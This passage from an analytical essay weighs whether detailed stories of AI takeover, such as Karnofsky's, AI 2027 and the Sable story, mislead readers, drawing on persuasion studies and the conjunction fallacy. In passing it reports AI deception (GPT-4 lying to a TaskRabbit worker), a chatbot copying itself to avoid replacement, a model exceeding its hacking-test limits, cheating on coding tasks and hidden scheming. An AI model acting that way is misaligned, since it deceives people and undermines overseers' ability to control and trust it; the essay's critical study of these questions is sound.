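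### Lectures, articles and made-to-measure stories

The remaining studies don't test Karnofsky's story, but they give some idea of how easily people change their minds about subjects like this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it. Most of the 815 participants read neutral articles, some of which used phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to their views.

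A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI in a single sitting, and their stated views shifted substantially, at least immediately afterwards. These were ordinary articles with no plot, so a story isn't necessary for a shift of this kind. The main result is also relevant to Karnofsky's fear of sounding anthropomorphic. Human-sounding language may annoy critics, but in this experiment it did little by itself to change readers' opinions.

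*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

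Much of this apparently large change comes from the way the survey worked. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the one above it. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. There was no comparison group. About 180 people attended, all by choice, and only 89 could be matched across both surveys. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

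The newcomers in the audience are the most relevant to Karnofsky's purposes. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, or experts may already have heard the arguments. But Karnofsky had in mind readers who find the whole idea comical, and they probably wouldn't attend a lecture about extinction.

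Two much larger experiments tested stories properly, though on other subjects. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, concerned cyberattacks on satellites. Both randomly assigned people to write such a story, read an expert's story, or use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

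Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer to people's own lives than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one raised support by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. For science funding, it didn't clearly raise support more than writing about something unrelated did.

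The expert's story is the better guide to Karnofsky's, since in both cases every reader gets the same text. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the personal-story group, so subtracting the unrelated-writing result from the expert-story result gives a rough estimate of the expert story's effect. It made the issue feel closer than unrelated writing did, by about half a standard deviation in each experiment. But it barely affected policy views, with a difference of about −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites.

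Karnofsky's story may feel even more distant to readers. People usually respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to many anonymous ones, but his story has no named victim, and its only real characters are A and B.

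## Does a detailed story make catastrophe seem likelier than it is?

Details make a story easier to picture, but each one also makes the whole story less likely to come true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of them, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were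 judging how well each description resembled Linda, and adding "feminist" improves the resemblance even though fewer people fit the description.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes that reading less likely. Of these people, 82% still rated the combination higher. Training helped, since among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake on this version.

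Another of their experiments is closer to Karnofsky's case. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events.

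The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the break, and Karnofsky's plot gives a cause to readers who can't imagine how AI could take over. But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The group told about the invasion may have estimated too high at 0.47%, or the first group may have estimated too low at 0.14% because it hadn't thought of reasons for a break. A story about AI could likewise exaggerate the danger or correct a failure of imagination. Wilson's small test of Karnofsky's story doesn't show which, because it measured concern rather than estimates of probability.

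Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can show that something is feasible, but they thought scenarios were a bad way to estimate probabilities. One reason was that people overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underestimate the chance of outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways.

### Details as burdens

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to futurists in *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences. He advised readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to ask how anyone could know it. He once met someone enthralled by a theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to replicate for *any* reason than for that specific one. Evidence that they replicate at all doesn't support the theory's other details.

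The AI critic Gary Marcus used the Linda problem to criticize a story much more detailed than Karnofsky's, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In this 2025 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, each of which helps develop the next. In one ending the race continues, and in a second, more hopeful ending development slows. The project called the scenario a best guess and one of many possible futures, but also said its goal was predictive accuracy.

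In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction that never weighs the alternatives. He supposed that its darker ending required eight events, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. On those assumptions, the chance of all eight happening is about 1 in 26 billion.

Marcus is right that the scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but so is any other detailed account of the next decade, including the one that turns out to be true. His calculation also covers only the case where everything happens on schedule. When the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Delays like that make the scenario wrong but don't rule out its ending. Marcus accepted that a missed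 step would move the timeline back, though he thought some steps might never happen.

### One chain or many routes

A simple calculation shows why an unlikely story can have a fairly likely ending. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, not to estimate the risk from AI.

Suppose a catastrophe needs six stages, each with an 80% chance. If the stages are independent, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Suppose instead that ten routes lead to the same catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, and any one is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, which is also 26%. A story that described only one of those routes would have a 3% chance of coming true.

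Both results change a lot if the events are linked.

| | Independent | Partly linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages, all needed, 80% each | 26% | 62% | 80% |
| Ten routes, any one enough, 3% each | 26% | 10% | 3% |

Each partly linked stage after the first has a 95% chance of happening if the previous stage has happened. The ten partly linked routes all depend on a shared condition that has a 10% chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 30% chance of happening. "Fully linked" means the events happen together or not at all.

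One event can also make another less likely. If early thefts by AIs alarm people enough to stop deployment, a later stage becomes less likely, and the probability of the whole chain can fall as low as zero. If each route rules out the others, the probability that at least one happens rises slightly, to 30%.

Training is the obvious link between the stages of Karnofsky's story. If trial-and-error training reliably produces deceptive AIs, many of the later stages become more likely together. But the same link weakens the argument that catastrophe is likely because many routes lead to it, since most of those routes would be ruled out if training doesn't produce deceptive AIs. Someone who defends a long chain of events by saying that its stages are linked can't also treat the routes as independent.

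The AI Futures Project used similar reasoning in a reply to its critics. It left a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest out of its scenario because each was less likely than not. But it argued that if each had a 30% chance, at least one would probably happen. The chance is 66% if the three are independent, and lower if, for example, a war would cause a crash. The possibility of such shocks is partly why the project's single most likely date for very powerful AI was earlier than its median date.

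### The climate and the weather

Karnofsky defends his story by saying that only its key dynamics matter, not the details. He argues in a footnote that broad, long-run predictions are often easier than narrow, short-run ones. It is easier to predict that the planet will warm than whether it will rain next weekend.

The comparison works as a reply to the conjunction fallacy, because "the planet will warm" is compatible with any pattern of rain. But climate scientists can predict warming because they understand the physics and have long temperature records. Karnofsky would need comparable evidence that training tends to produce AIs with dangerous aims. He wrote the footnote for a different purpose, to explain why he found it easier to predict explosive progress from AI researchers than the first commercial uses of AI. Elsewhere in the post, he notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned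 AI range from about 1% to about 99%, which is more disagreement than anyone would expect about a well-understood trend.

Yudkowsky, who had warned futurists about details, later co-wrote a detailed story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developers. Sable releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and other resources, and it eventually makes Earth uninhabitable for humans.

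In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say their story follows one arbitrary route among many to the same endpoint. They think ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but they had no room for them. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be so strange that an accurate account would seem absurd, much as social media would have been hard to explain to someone in 1925.

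Yudkowsky and Soares openly admit here that a plausible story may not be a probable one, so they still need to show that the different routes do lead to disaster. They sketch three other ways a story could begin, including one in which AI spreads gradually through the economy while people patch its faults, much as in Karnofsky's plot. But imagining many routes to disaster doesn't show that most routes lead there, and Karnofsky also imagined three happy endings. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically weak or easy to align, and that their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of their book. More stories wouldn't settle whether those arguments are right.

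### What would count as good news?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book for using parables in place of testable claims. They wrote for Mechanize, an AI company, and began by acknowledging that critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their criticism was not aimed at Karnofsky.

They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains an 800-word conversation between aliens and over 1,400 words about a fictional company, but almost no research on real AI models. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested on today's systems, and compare accepting one to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but there is no reason to think so without specific evidence.

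Part of their case weakens the charge that the theory of alien AI drives is unfalsifiable. They argue that the authors' examples of real misbehaviour, such as AIs cheating on coding tasks, look human and so count against the theory. If the examples do count against it, the theory isn't completely unfalsifiable. Their objection to explaining every new result after the fact is more persuasive.

Karnofsky can also seem to discount any reassuring evidence. A powerful AI that behaves well may be hiding its misbehaviour, as Lance Armstrong hid his doping. A weak AI may behave well because it is unable to deceive anyone, so he compares studying it to testing human medicines only on mice. Even an absence of warning signs might mean only that progress was too fast to produce many.

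Good behaviour can still be useful evidence if the test is hard to cheat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that a safe one passes a test 95% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the AI is safe from 50% to only 51% if a deceptive one passes 90% of the time, but to 83% if a deceptive one passes 20% of the time. Karnofsky's claim is therefore testable if researchers can design tests that deceptive AIs would usually fail.

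Karnofsky's main hope for testing the story is digital neuroscience. Researchers could first try a method on models they had deliberately given hidden aims. If it reliably found those aims but found nothing similar in ordinary powerful models, his story would look much less likely. However, the story makes such findings easy to dismiss, because it suggests that the researchers behind them may be careless or corrupt. It would help to agree beforehand on which findings would count as reassuring.

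The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that such tests are possible. If the model had behaved just as well after researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested, that would have been some evidence against B's side of Karnofsky's debate.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses scheming in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory (July 2026). He wants developers to monitor models throughout training, so that they have a chance to catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it. He argues that current models fail by cheating at their task or pursuing it too eagerly, not by secretly working towards an unrelated goal. A clear case of a model secretly pursuing such a goal would be evidence against his view, but if careful monitoring kept finding none, that would weaken Karnofsky's.

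Karnofsky's claim is also more modest than the one in the book's title, since he concedes that misaligned AI may not turn out to be a problem. A claim that something *could* happen is hard to refute, even with many good results, but it gives little guidance on how worried to be.

### What gets lost in the retelling

Although details make invented stories more convincing, leaving them out can make an anecdote about real AI more frightening. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) gives an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has told audiences that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit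 card and a false name. They also dealt with the worker on the model's behalf and reminded it what it was doing, though the model did invent the excuse. Such details are easy to get wrong, and the magazine had to correct its own account of how people guided the model.

In the other example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The magazine traced this to an experiment in which researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had given it an email explaining how to make the copy. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. Both retellings left out that people had set the AI up to do what it did.

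The essay then overcorrects by concluding that there is no reason to fear AIs tricking people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require an AI to have a will to live, since staying switched on helps with almost any aim. Hinton made the same point to the magazine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, answered that a person who goes to fetch coffee doesn't first try to acquire all the world's resources. Yet she also warned that an AI with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role. After the essay appeared, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its hacking test without anyone telling it to.

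In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for a similar problem. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised "if and then" reasoning, in which a mere possibility is treated as a reason to act now. They worry that such speculation draws political attention away from present harms.

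Their policy examples don't show that detailed stories have this effect. One is a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a short extinction warning that had no plot. Karnofsky's story fell outside their review because it is a blog post, and it does discuss commercial pressure. *AI 2027* is a better example of a story reaching politicians, since the US vice president, JD Vance, has said he read it. Marcus feared the story would backfire by helping AI companies raise money and by encouraging hawks in the US and China to race. Karnofsky has a similar worry about the competition frame.

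Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. The Linda problem shows that people can judge plausibility badly when they go by how coherent a story is. Bareis and colleagues instead examine the assumptions behind each future, which is much like asking how anyone could know each detail.

### Several futures at once

Another remedy is to offer more than one story. Barak describes five overlapping kinds of disaster:

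- people misusing AI to cause a catastrophe
- loss of control to misaligned AI
- a few people gaining too much power
- a global shift towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine

If things go badly, he expects the hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

Barak's list shows that preventing one disaster may make another more likely, a problem that a single story can hide. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations could reduce misuse, but it could also give those organisations too much power. Karnofsky mentions disasters other than misaligned AI only briefly, after his story ends, so a reader may think mainly about how to prevent the one in the story.

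The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) presents five scenarios with two endings each. In one, AI progress stalls and people get useful, modest tools. In another, AIs that seemed trustworthy assassinate political leaders and take over. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, whose answers can be combined in 512 ways. They discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

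Readers can't get probabilities by counting the endings in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, so the one ending in ten titled "Loss of control" doesn't imply a 10% chance of it. The Centre calls the scenarios "not predictive", and it left out futures with powerful, freely available AI and no large-scale misuse because they were less useful for planning, not because they were unlikely.

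Sets like this are mainly for officials to test whether a policy would work in very different futures. The British government published its own set of five for this purpose (GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*). In one, AI systems control critical infrastructure and can coordinate to pursue harmful goals, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

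General readers may not want to read ten endings, and a long list leaves less room to explain how any one disaster would happen. Two stories might be enough. Karnofsky could print his catastrophe story beside "Success without dignity", so that readers are less likely to mistake a vivid ending for a probable one.
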